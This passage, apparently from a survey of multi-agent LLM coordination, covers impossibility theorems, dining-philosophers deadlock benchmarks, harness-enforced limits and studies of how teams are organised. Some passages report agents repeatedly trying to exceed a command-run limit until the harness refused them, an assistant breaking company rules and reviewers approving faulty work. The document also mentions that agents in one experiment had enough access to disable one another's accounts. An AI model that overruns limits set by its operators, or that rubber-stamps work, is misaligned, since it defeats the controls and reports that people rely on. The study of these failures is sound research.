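The theorem already implied that no method could reliably beat guessing here, so the experiment is mostly an illustration. It doesn't show how often real teams lack a deciding fact, because Heng built the tasks to lack one. The tasks also gave the agent no safe alternative. In many real jobs, "stop and ask" is valid in every look-alike situation, so the impossibility result doesn't apply.

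The theorem also doesn't apply when one agent has the fact but fails to pass it on, as with the phone agent that never mentioned the right username. The team had what it needed, so a better protocol could have fixed the problem. If no agent has the fact, a single agent with everything the team knows would fail too. Under the definition used here, this is a problem of missing information and not strictly a coordination failure.

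A designer can give the agents more information, but a partial hint may not help much. With three look-alike situations, a yes-or-no hint leaves two of them indistinguishable, so the guaranteed success rate rises only from 1/3 to 1/2. Finding the smallest set of facts that distinguishes all look-alike situations needing different actions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A sufficient set is much easier to find if the designer can list the possible situations. Whenever two of them look the same but need different actions, the designer adds a fact that tells them apart.

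Even when the team has all the facts, checks between pairs of agents can miss a contradiction. Suppose agents A and B must use the same file format, B and C must use the same format, and A and C must use different ones. Any two of these requirements can hold together, but all three cannot. Heng shows that checking larger groups doesn't solve this in general, because for any fixed group size, some contradictions show up only in a larger group. Pairwise checks are enough when the overlaps between agents' work form a tree, as when a planner hands work to a coder, who hands it to a tester.

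### The cost of planning with partial views

A planner could perhaps avoid much of this by working out in advance what every agent should do in every situation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) analyzes how much computation that takes.

The model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The environment changes state partly at random and partly in response to all the agents' actions. Each agent makes its own observations, and the agents share one reward. A joint plan gives each agent an action for every sequence of observations it could make. The planner knows exactly how the environment works and must determine whether some joint plan has an expected total reward of at least a given amount over a fixed number of steps.

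| Who acts | Complexity | Worst-case computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | Grows moderately with the size of the problem |
| One agent with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents with separate partial views | NEXP-complete | Provably more than any polynomial, and most likely doubly exponential |

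NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in exponential time. A "complete" problem is one in the class that is as hard as any other in it. Many hardness results depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, but a NEXP-completeness result does not, because mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve some problems in NEXP.

The number of possible plans gives some idea of the difficulty. Suppose an agent acts ten times, and each time it first makes one of two observations and then chooses one of two actions. It could face 2,046 histories, so it has 2^2,046 possible plans, a number with 616 digits. Adding an eleventh step more than squares that number. An agent working alone has just as many plans, but it can work out what to do for the history it actually meets. In a team, each agent's best action depends on what its partner would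 do after observations that the agent can't see, and the partner's best action depends on the agent's plan. The planner therefore has to choose complete plans for all the agents together.

Bernstein and colleagues prove the result by reducing a known NEXP-complete puzzle to a planning problem for two agents. The puzzle is to cover a huge square grid with a few types of tile, where only certain types may be adjacent. The environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its cell. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same cell, incompatible tiles for neighbouring cells, or the wrong tile for the top left corner. Neither agent knows which cell the other has, so they can only be sure of never losing a point if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether a perfect joint plan exists is therefore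 at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

The environment reveals both positions one binary digit at a time, so it needs only 80 steps even when the grid has about a million cells on each side. If the agents could tell each other their cells, the task would be trivial, because they would only have to find two tiles that fit.

So no mechanism can compute the best joint plan quickly for every configuration of this kind. The theorem concerns the hardest possible problems, so it doesn't rule out a method that is fast in typical cases, and few office or coding tasks resemble a trillion-cell tiling puzzle. A team can also settle for a plan that works well enough, without knowing how close it is to the best. If agents can freely share everything they observe, they can plan like one agent with a partial view, which is easier, though still hard in the worst case.

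### Which learning rules fail to reach equilibrium

Agents with different goals could instead learn from experience, adjusting their strategies until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may involve chance, such as choosing each of two options half the time. The question is whether any single learning rule leads to an equilibrium in every game.

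Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study "uncoupled" rules, under which a player may react to its own payoffs and to everyone's current strategies, but not to the other players' payoffs. The restriction is natural because it is much easier to see what others do than why they do it. They prove that for every uncoupled rule that is deterministic and smooth and runs in continuous time, there is a game with a single Nash equilibrium, which the rule is not guaranteed to reach.

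In one version of the proof, three players each choose between two options. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each option half the time. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, only player 1's equilibrium strategy changes. Player 1 must now choose one option, say, 51 percent of the time to keep player 3 indifferent between its two options. A rule that works in the new game must keep player 1 at 51 percent when the others are at 50 percent.

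But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and it can't use player 3's. So in the original game it must also stay at 51 percent when the others are at 50, although the equilibrium is at 50. Player 1 therefore doesn't correct its own drift, and the same argument applies to the other two players. Near the equilibrium, a table of numbers (the Jacobian matrix) describes how each player's drift affects each player's next move. The numbers on its diagonal, which describe each player's reaction to its own drift, are all zero. The matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal, so they also add up to zero. Small drifts die out in the way the theorem requires only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Numbers with negative real parts can't add up to zero, so some small drift doesn't die out.

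Some obstacles remain even when players can use each other's payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers all continuous rules that are deterministic and have no memory, so that the players' current strategies alone determine how they move next. It presents a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop inside the space of possible strategies. The loop has a hole and the space does not, so none of these rules can draw every starting point into the loop in the orderly way that the paper's definition of convergence requires.

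Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* how narrow that result is. Its proof needs the strictest of several definitions of convergence and a degenerate game, meaning one whose payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost all games lack. For non-degenerate games, there are rules that always reach an equilibrium. The simplest picks an equilibrium and moves every player straight towards it. But the players have to find that equilibrium before they can take the first step, and no efficient method for finding one is known. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always reaches an equilibrium is this hard to compute, but they have proved it only for certain kinds of rule.

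Exactly what fails therefore depends on the rule:

| Learning rule | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|
| Uncoupled, smooth, deterministic, continuous time | For each rule, some game with a single equilibrium defeats it |
| Continuous, deterministic, no memory, any payoffs known | One degenerate game defeats every rule, under the strictest definition of convergence |
| The same, in non-degenerate games only | Successful rules exist, but the known ones are intractable to compute |
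| Uncoupled, with random experiments and memory of the last two rounds | Some rules reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 wherever one exists |

The last row comes from a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. The result covers only games with a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random. Some games, including the ring of three players, have none.

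There are other ways around the 2003 theorem. Uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in some families of games, including two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They can also reach a correlated equilibrium, in which players condition their choices on a common signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, that either the learning rule or the kind of equilibrium has to involve coordination.

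Hard cases may also be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) examines a simple rule under which players tend to switch to their best response but sometimes stay put. Among games that have a pure equilibrium, the share in which this rule is certain to reach one is at least 1 − e^(−cn), where *n* is the number of players and *c* is a positive constant. With many players, this share is close to 1. But it is measured over all such games, and the situations people put agents in are not a random sample of them.

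Language-model agents do not fit the assumptions behind the negative results very well, because their outputs are partly random and their context can include a record of earlier rounds. This removes a reason to think they must fail to reach equilibrium, but it doesn't show that they will reach it. An equilibrium can also leave every agent worse off than cooperation would, as mutual defection does in the prisoner's dilemma.

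### What this rules out and what it leaves open

These results show that no mechanism can guarantee coordination in every configuration, and the coordinated attack problem alone is enough to prove it. A single agent that could operate both halves of the live service could easily switch them together, so when two agents fail to do it, the failure is one of coordination. If their messages may be lost and they have no other link, no mechanism that leaves those conditions in place can guarantee success, even if the agents use a better model.

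A selection procedure can't restore the guarantee, since in some configurations there is no mechanism for it to select. Nor can it always find the best joint plan quickly where one exists. (Payments and penalties have further limits of their own.)

Guarantees are still possible for restricted classes of configurations, and designers can often move a system into such a class. For instance, if every command run has to pass through one counter, the limit holds even if the agents lack common knowledge of the total. Agents also do not need common knowledge when a single operation makes two switches together, or when they are shown the fact that determines what they should do. Each of these changes has drawbacks. The component that makes both switches can crash, and some facts are private or hard to collect.

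These theorems do not cover many of the failures that researchers have recorded. When ChatDev's reviewer approved the faulty chess program, no message had gone missing, and the reviewer could have tested the program. No theorem makes that failure unavoidable, so a remedy could still prevent it most of the time, and perhaps in other systems too.

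## Rules for shared resources and enforced shared state

Since the 1960s, computer scientists have developed methods to stop programs from interfering with each other, and have proved that some of them work. These methods either give every agent a rule for using shared resources or have ordinary software enforce the rule. The proofs also apply to language models if the agents follow the rule or cannot break it.

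### Five philosophers and five forks

The standard example is the dining philosophers problem, which Dijkstra published in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971). Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. To eat, a philosopher needs the forks on its left and right, and it puts them down afterwards. The forks stand for anything that only one agent can use at a time, such as a file that an agent has locked.

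Suppose all five follow the same plan, which is to pick up the left fork, then the right one, and to wait if a neighbour has the fork they need. If they start together, this happens:

1. Each philosopher picks up its left fork, so no fork remains on the table.
2. Each reaches for its right fork, but the neighbour on that side is already holding it.
3. Each waits. Nobody puts down a fork before eating, and nobody can eat.

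The plan works for a philosopher whose neighbours are not hungry. It fails only when all of them follow it at the same moment.

One remedy is to number the philosophers from 0 to 4, counting to the right, and have even-numbered philosophers reach for their right fork first and odd-numbered ones for their left. Philosophers 0 and 1 then both start with the fork between them, and only one of them can get it. The same is true of 2 and 3, while 4 starts with the fork it shares with 0. At most three philosophers can therefore hold a first fork at once, so the five can never hold one each. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 get theirs. Since 1 and 3 hold nothing, 2 and 4 can each take a second fork and eat. When 4 has finished, 0 can eat too.

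To see that this always works, write 0-1 for the fork between philosophers 0 and 1, and put the forks in this order:

0-1, 2-3, 4-0, 1-2, 3-4

Under the even-odd rule, every philosopher takes the earlier of its two forks first. A philosopher that holds one fork and waits for another is therefore waiting for a later one. The philosopher holding that fork is either eating or waiting for an even later one. There are only five forks, so the chain must end with a philosopher that can eat. Dijkstra used this argument for any finite arrangement of agents and resources, though he found the solution ugly because the order is arbitrary.

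The rule works because the philosophers have different numbers. Lehmann and Rabin proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981) that if all the philosophers run the same deterministic program without a central controller, the program can't guarantee that they avoid deadlock. If they start in the same state and move in step, they stay in the same state, so whenever one holds its left fork, they all do. Random choices can put them in different states, and Lehmann and Rabin gave a randomized program under which every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability 1. Their algorithms don't work for every layout of forks and philosophers, but a later algorithm, in which philosophers give their forks random priorities, works for all layouts.

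### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used copies of one language model at a time as the dining philosophers. On each turn an agent saw the state of its two forks and chose to grab the left one, grab the right one, release what it held, or wait. The prompt warned the agents about deadlock but did not tell them how to avoid it.

A run lasted up to 30 turns. It counted as a deadlock if, at the end of any turn, the philosophers held every fork and none of them had two. This is strict, because an agent could still have released its fork on the next turn. Runs in which time ran out before everyone had eaten enough also counted. These are the results with five philosophers and no messages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

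| Model | Runs in each mode | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% |
| Random legal moves | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% |

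Agents that moved at random deadlocked less often than any of the models, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Copies of one model often all reach the same way at once, which agents moving at random seldom do.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 stalled even when agents acted in turn, which should make the task easy because each agent can see what the previous one did. In the deadlocked Claude runs, agents waited on about 36 percent of their moves, compared with 11 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On their other moves, the Claude agents mostly tried to grab forks that were not free. No agent released a fork before time ran out.

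Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst model when all acted at once, and changed the conditions around it:

| Change | Runs | Deadlock | Meals per turn, whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Even-odd rule in the prompt | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
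| Advice to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5.0% | 0.59 |
| Memory of the last five turns | 20 | 90.0% | 0.27 |
| Ten philosophers and ten forks | 30 | 10.0% | 1.11 |

One round of messages hardly helps, probably because all the agents write at the same moment. They can all announce that they will take their left forks, but they have to act before anyone can respond to the conflict. Three rounds give them time to notice the conflict and agree on who goes first. With three rounds, agents did what they had announced about 76 percent of the time, but this took four to five times as many model calls.

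The even-odd rule adds no overhead and produced the most meals of any change with five philosophers. It also divided the meals least evenly, with a fairness score of 0.41, where 1 means equal shares. The rule prevents a circular wait, but it doesn't stop one philosopher from losing every race for a fork. In DPBench, the lower-numbered philosopher always won when two reached for the same fork, which may have made the split more uneven.

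The improvement with ten philosophers is close to what we would expect if the agents choose independently. If five agents have a 7.4 percent chance of jamming on any one turn, they have a 90 percent chance of jamming at least once in 30 turns. For ten agents to jam, twice as many choices must coincide, so their chance per turn is roughly 7.4 percent squared, or 0.55 percent. Over 30 turns that is 15 percent, not far from the observed 10. But the ten philosophers also had ten forks, so this result is no reason to add agents when the number of forks stays the same.

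The paper's conclusion that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate is too strong. Under the same protocol, the deadlock rate ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the model. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the larger group on only two language models, and the new prompts, repeated messages and memory only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even for that model, no deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent. The proof covers every model that obeys the even-odd rule, but we can only find out which models obey it by testing them.

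Newer models still deadlock. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five agents acting one at a time in shuffled order for five rounds, with 30 runs per model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 percent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. These results don't show whether models have improved since DPBench, because the rules of the two tests differ too much.

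Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17 percent of those runs, but none of its philosophers ever ate. Agents can easily avoid deadlock while getting nothing done, so a test of such rules also has to measure how much work the agents complete.

### Why copies of one model collide

Lehmann and Rabin's proof concerns philosophers that run identical programs, which copies of a language model nearly do. Anthropic points out that only the model, the software around it and the context distinguish one agent from another. When all three are the same or similar, agents tend to do the same thing, even with a huge range of options. The 18 of 30 agents that gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop", had all started at the same time.

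Stories showed the same pattern. With no guidance on what to write about, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have talked to one another and chosen different projects.

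Such similarity can be harmful when agents share a resource. The agents that flooded the job queue had all come up with the same tactic, and the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions, their motivations and the model. The platform could also remove the problem directly by adding each agent's number to its branch names and giving each agent one place in the queue however often it asks. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

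Agents sometimes collide because there is effectively only one task. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes 16 agents that claimed tasks by writing lock files to a shared code repository. If two claimed the same task, git, the software that manages the repository, forced the later one to choose another. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

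Carlini solved this by changing the test. The new harness compiled most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' own compiler, so different agents hit different bugs. The random selection broke the symmetry between the agents, as a philosopher's coin flip does, but the harness made the selection, so the agents did not have to agree on anything.

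### Letting the harness refuse

A rule that agents enforce themselves can fail whenever one of them forgets it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, let agents manage their own locks on a shared task list. Some agents held locks too long or never released them, and others changed the list without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

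The alternative is to have the harness enforce the rule, for example by counting command runs and refusing the twenty-first. The harness has to check the total and add to it in one indivisible step. Heng gives the example of two agents with a shared budget of 10 and nothing spent so far. Either could validly spend 6, but if both check the total before either payment is recorded, they spend 12.

Heng tested this on the TeamBench job with a limit of 20 runs. All the teams used GPT-6 Sol, and there were five runs in each condition:

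| Condition | Teams over the limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 command runs |
| Team sees the live count | 4 of 5 | Median fell from 70 to 29 |
| Harness refuses the 21st run | 0 of 5 | Every team stopped at exactly 20 |

Knowing the total made the agents more sparing, but they still tried to exceed the limit, and the harness had to refuse between 1 and 32 extra attempts per run. Although there were only five runs, the drop from four violations to none would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The refusals did not reduce progress, as the average partial-completion score on this job was 0.87 with enforcement and 0.86 without.

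Separate quotas worked at least as well as a common counter. When the Executor could make 14 runs and the Verifier 6, no team exceeded its run limit, and four of five completed the job, compared with two of five under the common counter. The comparison is not quite fair, because the teams with the common counter also had to pass an extra check before signing off. With quotas, however, an agent that runs out cannot use another agent's remaining runs.

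Heng claims more generally that some component has to "own" each shared constraint, meaning that it holds the relevant facts and can refuse an action that breaks the rule. This component need not be a new kind of harness. In one test, a customer's account changed while a phone company's AI assistant was partway through a job, so an action the assistant was about to take was no longer allowed. The assistant broke a rule in 14 of 34 cases without any check, and in none with an ordinary check of the current account. Heng's harness did no better than the ordinary check.

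The ordinary check and Heng's harness differed when the current account did not contain the deciding fact. If a figure changed after the assistant had read it, the ordinary check let the outdated action through in all 10 cases, while Heng's harness, which had recorded what the assistant read, blocked all 10. If something silently undid a completed change, Heng's harness detected this and alerted the assistant, which redid the work in all 15 cases. With the ordinary check, the average score on those tasks was 0.07 out of 1.

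Conventional tools also matched the harness on a problem from aircraft design, where four calculations have to agree on shared values. Repeating the calculations until they converged, a standard numerical method, solved all 86 cases with the same amount of work as the harness. Heng had predicted these ties. They suggest that developers can often use a counter, a version check or a database they already have, as long as it tracks the right fact. But Heng planted the failures in the phone-company test, so they don't show how often agents meet such problems in practice.

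### Outdated information and slow agents

A counter is a simple case because every action changes a single number. Agents that edit code or run servers read many things, think for a while, and then act on what they read. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many coordination failures are conflicts over shared data. For example, one agent reads a file and starts writing code that uses a function in it, while another agent renames the function. Each agent does its own job correctly, but the program no longer works.

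Such conflicts are more likely with language models than with ordinary programs. A tool call may take milliseconds, but the model may think for seconds or minutes first, and other agents can change things in the meantime. *S-Bus* (2026) describes another version of the problem, in which two agents read the same text, each prepares a valid change, and the later change silently overwrites the earlier one. It notes that three popular toolkits for building agent teams have no rule about who may write to shared text.

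Yang and colleagues probably overstate how often outdated or inconsistent information causes failures. They blame it for the whole MAST group "inter-agent misalignment", which makes up 36.9 percent of recorded failures. But the most common failure in that group was an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without a second agent. They have better evidence that separating agents' work helps. In one set of coding tests they cite, agents with separate working copies and a check before merging scored 63.3 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for agents without that separation and 57.2 percent for a single agent.

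Agents working on a live system can't each have a separate copy, and dividing up what each may change doesn't always prevent conflicts. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a faulty update had left three services on a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of them, using whatever version it was running. A listed the services before B's copy existed, and B read the service's version before A repaired the service. The agents never changed the same thing and both reported success, but B's copy was on the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up on the good version.

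Databases have two classic ways to prevent this. With locks, nobody can change anything an agent has read until that agent has finished. With optimistic control, agents work freely, but an agent has to start again if something it read has changed. Both assume that jobs are short. Lyu and colleagues tried them on ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to conflict, with ten trials per pair, using DeepSeek's v4 flash model:

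| Method | Outcome | Speed compared with one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Correct in 13% of trials | About 1.5 times |
| Locks | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 1.04 times |
| Optimistic control | 0.95 restarts per trial, 83% more tokens | 0.93 times |
| CoAgent | Correct about 5% less often than one agent at a time | 1.4 times |

The locks caused deadlocks because agents read widely at the start, so each soon needed to change something the other had locked. Taking the locks in a fixed order would prevent this, as it does in the dining philosophers problem. But an agent would have to know at the start everything it would need, and agents usually find that out as they work.

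CoAgent ranks the agents at launch and aims for the result they would have reached by working one after another in that order. When an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, the software notifies the second agent, which decides whether its plan still holds and repairs only the affected steps. Notices go only from higher-priority agents to lower-priority ones, because otherwise two agents could keep correcting their work in response to each other forever.

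Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state matches the chosen order, but the proof assumes that agents judge the notices correctly. In 5 of 100 trials, the agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the model, unlike the limit of 20 runs. Agents also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email or a payment, so CoAgent holds these back until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

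### What these methods require

Whoever sets up a guard has to know in advance which resource needs protecting. Heng's first attempt at the budget experiment failed for this reason. Across 27 runs, teams with a guard in the harness passed no more often than teams without one. The guard worked, but it limited a total that the task already kept within bounds and did not count command runs, of which the teams made between 22 and 67. For version checks, the harness also has to observe what each agent has read. According to Lyu and colleagues, S-Bus could not observe 74 percent of the reads in one set of coding tasks.

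CoAgent partly avoids this by adding protected tools during the work. When an agent needs an action that no existing tool covers, a second agent, which can inspect the system but not change it, writes a tool that declares what it reads, what it changes and how to undo it. Starting with no tools, the second agent built 25 over 71 server-maintenance tasks. The working agent completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with unrestricted commands. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the tools' hints about where to look for faults, so the result is stronger evidence that the method is practical than that it improves coordination.

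The rule must also be one that software can check. Software can easily enforce a limit of 20 command runs or refuse an action while the agent has unread messages, but it cannot easily enforce "approve only good work". Heng's harness accepted an approval only if a visible test also passed on a rerun. On a job that involved writing tests, this reduced unjustified approvals from five of five runs to two of five. The remaining two presumably occurred because faulty work can pass the visible test. If the rule depends on a fact that the harness cannot observe, the missing-information theorem that limits the agents also limits enforcement.

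Finally, enforcement works only if someone controls the platform and the agents can't switch the enforcement off. One of Carlini's agents ran a command meant to stop other programs and accidentally killed the loop that kept it running. In Anthropic's experiment with three rival programming languages, the agents had enough access to disable one another's accounts, so a lock file would have offered little protection. A company can put all its own agents behind one harness, but when agents from several companies share a calendar or a market, there may be no operator who can enforce a rule on all of them. The rule then works only if the agents, or the people who run them, choose to follow it.

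## Choosing how the agents are organised

Whoever controls the platform can also decide how the agents divide the work and which of them can talk to each other, without training a new model. An organisation that did well nearly everywhere would be a transferable remedy, but if the best one depends on the task or the model, developers need a selection procedure. Much of the evidence on both possibilities comes from the scaling study by Kim and colleagues.

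### Five organisations and one wrong number

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team, usually with three working agents each. To see how they differ, suppose the job is to compare three companies' profits, and an agent misreads $40 million as $40 billion.

A single agent reads all the accounts itself. The wrong figure stays in its context, and everything it writes afterwards may build on it. But the agent also sees the other two companies' figures, so it may notice that the wrong figure is a thousand times too large.

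Independent agents each do part of the work without communicating. A final step combines their answers without checking them, so if one agent gets a figure wrong, the error ends up in the result.

In a centralised team, an extra agent called the orchestrator assigns work to the worker agents, reads their results and writes the final answer. It can question a suspicious figure before using it. If it misses a mistake, no other agent will catch it, because the workers don't see one another's results.

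Decentralised agents share their findings with each other over several rounds of debate and then settle on an answer. If one of three agents reports a wrong figure, the other two can challenge it, but they can also adopt it.

A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers message one another. Both the orchestrator and the other workers can check the figure, but it can spread among the workers before the orchestrator sees it.

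### Results when only the organisation changed

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, an organisation and a benchmark (a standard set of tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most are now more than a year old. Every organisation had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

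Four of the six benchmarks gave these average results. The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so "+81%" means that success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions about companies) | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across web pages) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
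| Workbench (office tasks such as email) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can look at revenue while another looks at costs and a third compares competitors. In PlanCraft, each crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, so the agents can do little in parallel. Their messages also use up budget that they need for planning.

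Averaged over these four benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6 percent of the time. Decentralised teams succeeded 47.7 percent of the time, centralised teams 46.3, hybrid teams 45.2 and independent teams 37.0. None of these team structures is a good candidate for a transferable remedy, since the best of them beat a single agent by only about one percentage point.

The budgets differed in some respects. Centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and solved about a third as many tasks per thousand tokens. The extra turns should have helped the teams, so this difference may explain part of the gain on Finance Agent, but it can't explain the poor results on PlanCraft.

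Mixing strong and weak models did not help much either. On BrowseComp-Plus, mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher.

Kim and colleagues also used records of the runs to measure how much each organisation amplified errors. Relative to a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. They attribute the low figure for centralised teams to the orchestrator, which reviews the workers' output before combining it.

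This cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Single agents failed 53.4 percent of these tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail less than twice as often. Independent teams failed 63 percent, about 1.2 times as often, and centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. On the rate of factual errors, independent teams did 4.6 percent worse than single agents, while teams with some form of checking did 22.7 percent better. Teams with checking did better than teams without it on both measures, but the measures differ on how much checking matters and on whether teams that check do better than a single agent.

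### The 45 percent rule

Since the best organisation varied, Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a system's score from features such as the number of tools, the number of agents and how well a single agent does on the same task. In the version with all six benchmarks, two terms determine whether adding agents helps:

effect of adding agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × P

Here P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is positive when P is low and reaches zero at 0.040 ÷ 0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45 percent. It therefore makes sense to try one agent first. A team may do better if that agent succeeds less than 45 percent of the time, but probably won't if it succeeds more often. This is plausibly because a strong agent leaves its teammates few mistakes to fix, while coordinating them takes just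 as much work.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs, a centralised team solved more tasks than a single agent with one model and fewer with another. GPT-5 nano solved 1 of 20 tasks (5 percent) alone and 7 (35 percent) in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 (70 percent) alone and 10 (50 percent) in the same kind of team. With only 20 tasks behind each score, the margin of error is up to about 20 percentage points either way.

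In 94 percent of cases across SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. But a developer doesn't know in advance which team will be best. On Terminal-Bench, each of the six models that scored below 45 percent alone did better in at least one kind of team. In the centralised team, though, two of them improved, two stayed the same and two got worse. The rule is more useful above the threshold, where even the best team rarely beat the single agent.

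The full formula, which also chooses between the teams, made the correct choice in 87 percent of held-out configurations. Random choice would get 20 percent, and a model based only on capability got 54 percent. Yet the formula's cross-validated R², the share of the variation in scores that it explained, was only 0.373.

These numbers are compatible because choosing an organisation only requires ranking the options correctly. Suppose the formula predicts 60 percent for a single agent and 50 percent for a team, and the true scores are 30 and 20 percent. Both predictions are off by 30 points, but the formula still correctly picks the single agent. Similarly, a benchmark that is harder than expected for every organisation lowers R² without changing the ranking.

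When Kim and colleagues applied the formula to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, its predictions were off by only 7.7 points on average, but it identified the wrong organisation as best for all three. It predicted that hybrid teams would score 56 percent with each model, but they scored 39, 44 and 40. Centralised or decentralised teams did best, at 48 to 50 percent. The 87 percent figure also comes from held-out cases on benchmarks already used to fit the formula, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of task.

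### From universal equation to practical rule

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, makes more modest claims than the first preprint, from December 2025. The preprint covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, reported an R² of 0.513 and called its formula "the first universal equation for agentic systems". Adding two benchmarks brought the total to 260 configurations and lowered R² to 0.373. The journal version describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The 87 percent figure is the same in both.

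The caution is justified, because the threshold comes from the particular tasks and teams in the study. Configurations from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, and after a correction for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). A single agent's score still helped to predict a system's score after the correction. This mainly shows that the same tasks are easy for single agents and for teams, although Kim and colleagues count it as support for the threshold.

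The tasks may also have influenced where the threshold fell. Teams helped most on Finance Agent, which was easy to divide and hard for a single agent. PlanCraft was difficult to divide, and single agents did fairly well on it. With so few benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of a strong single agent from the effect of a task that doesn't divide well.

### Does the rule hold for customer service?

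Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in a setting it had not been fitted to. Their agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They compared a single agent with a centralised team, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. Both had a limit on the number of tokens they could write per conversation. The study covered six models and about 7,950 conversations.

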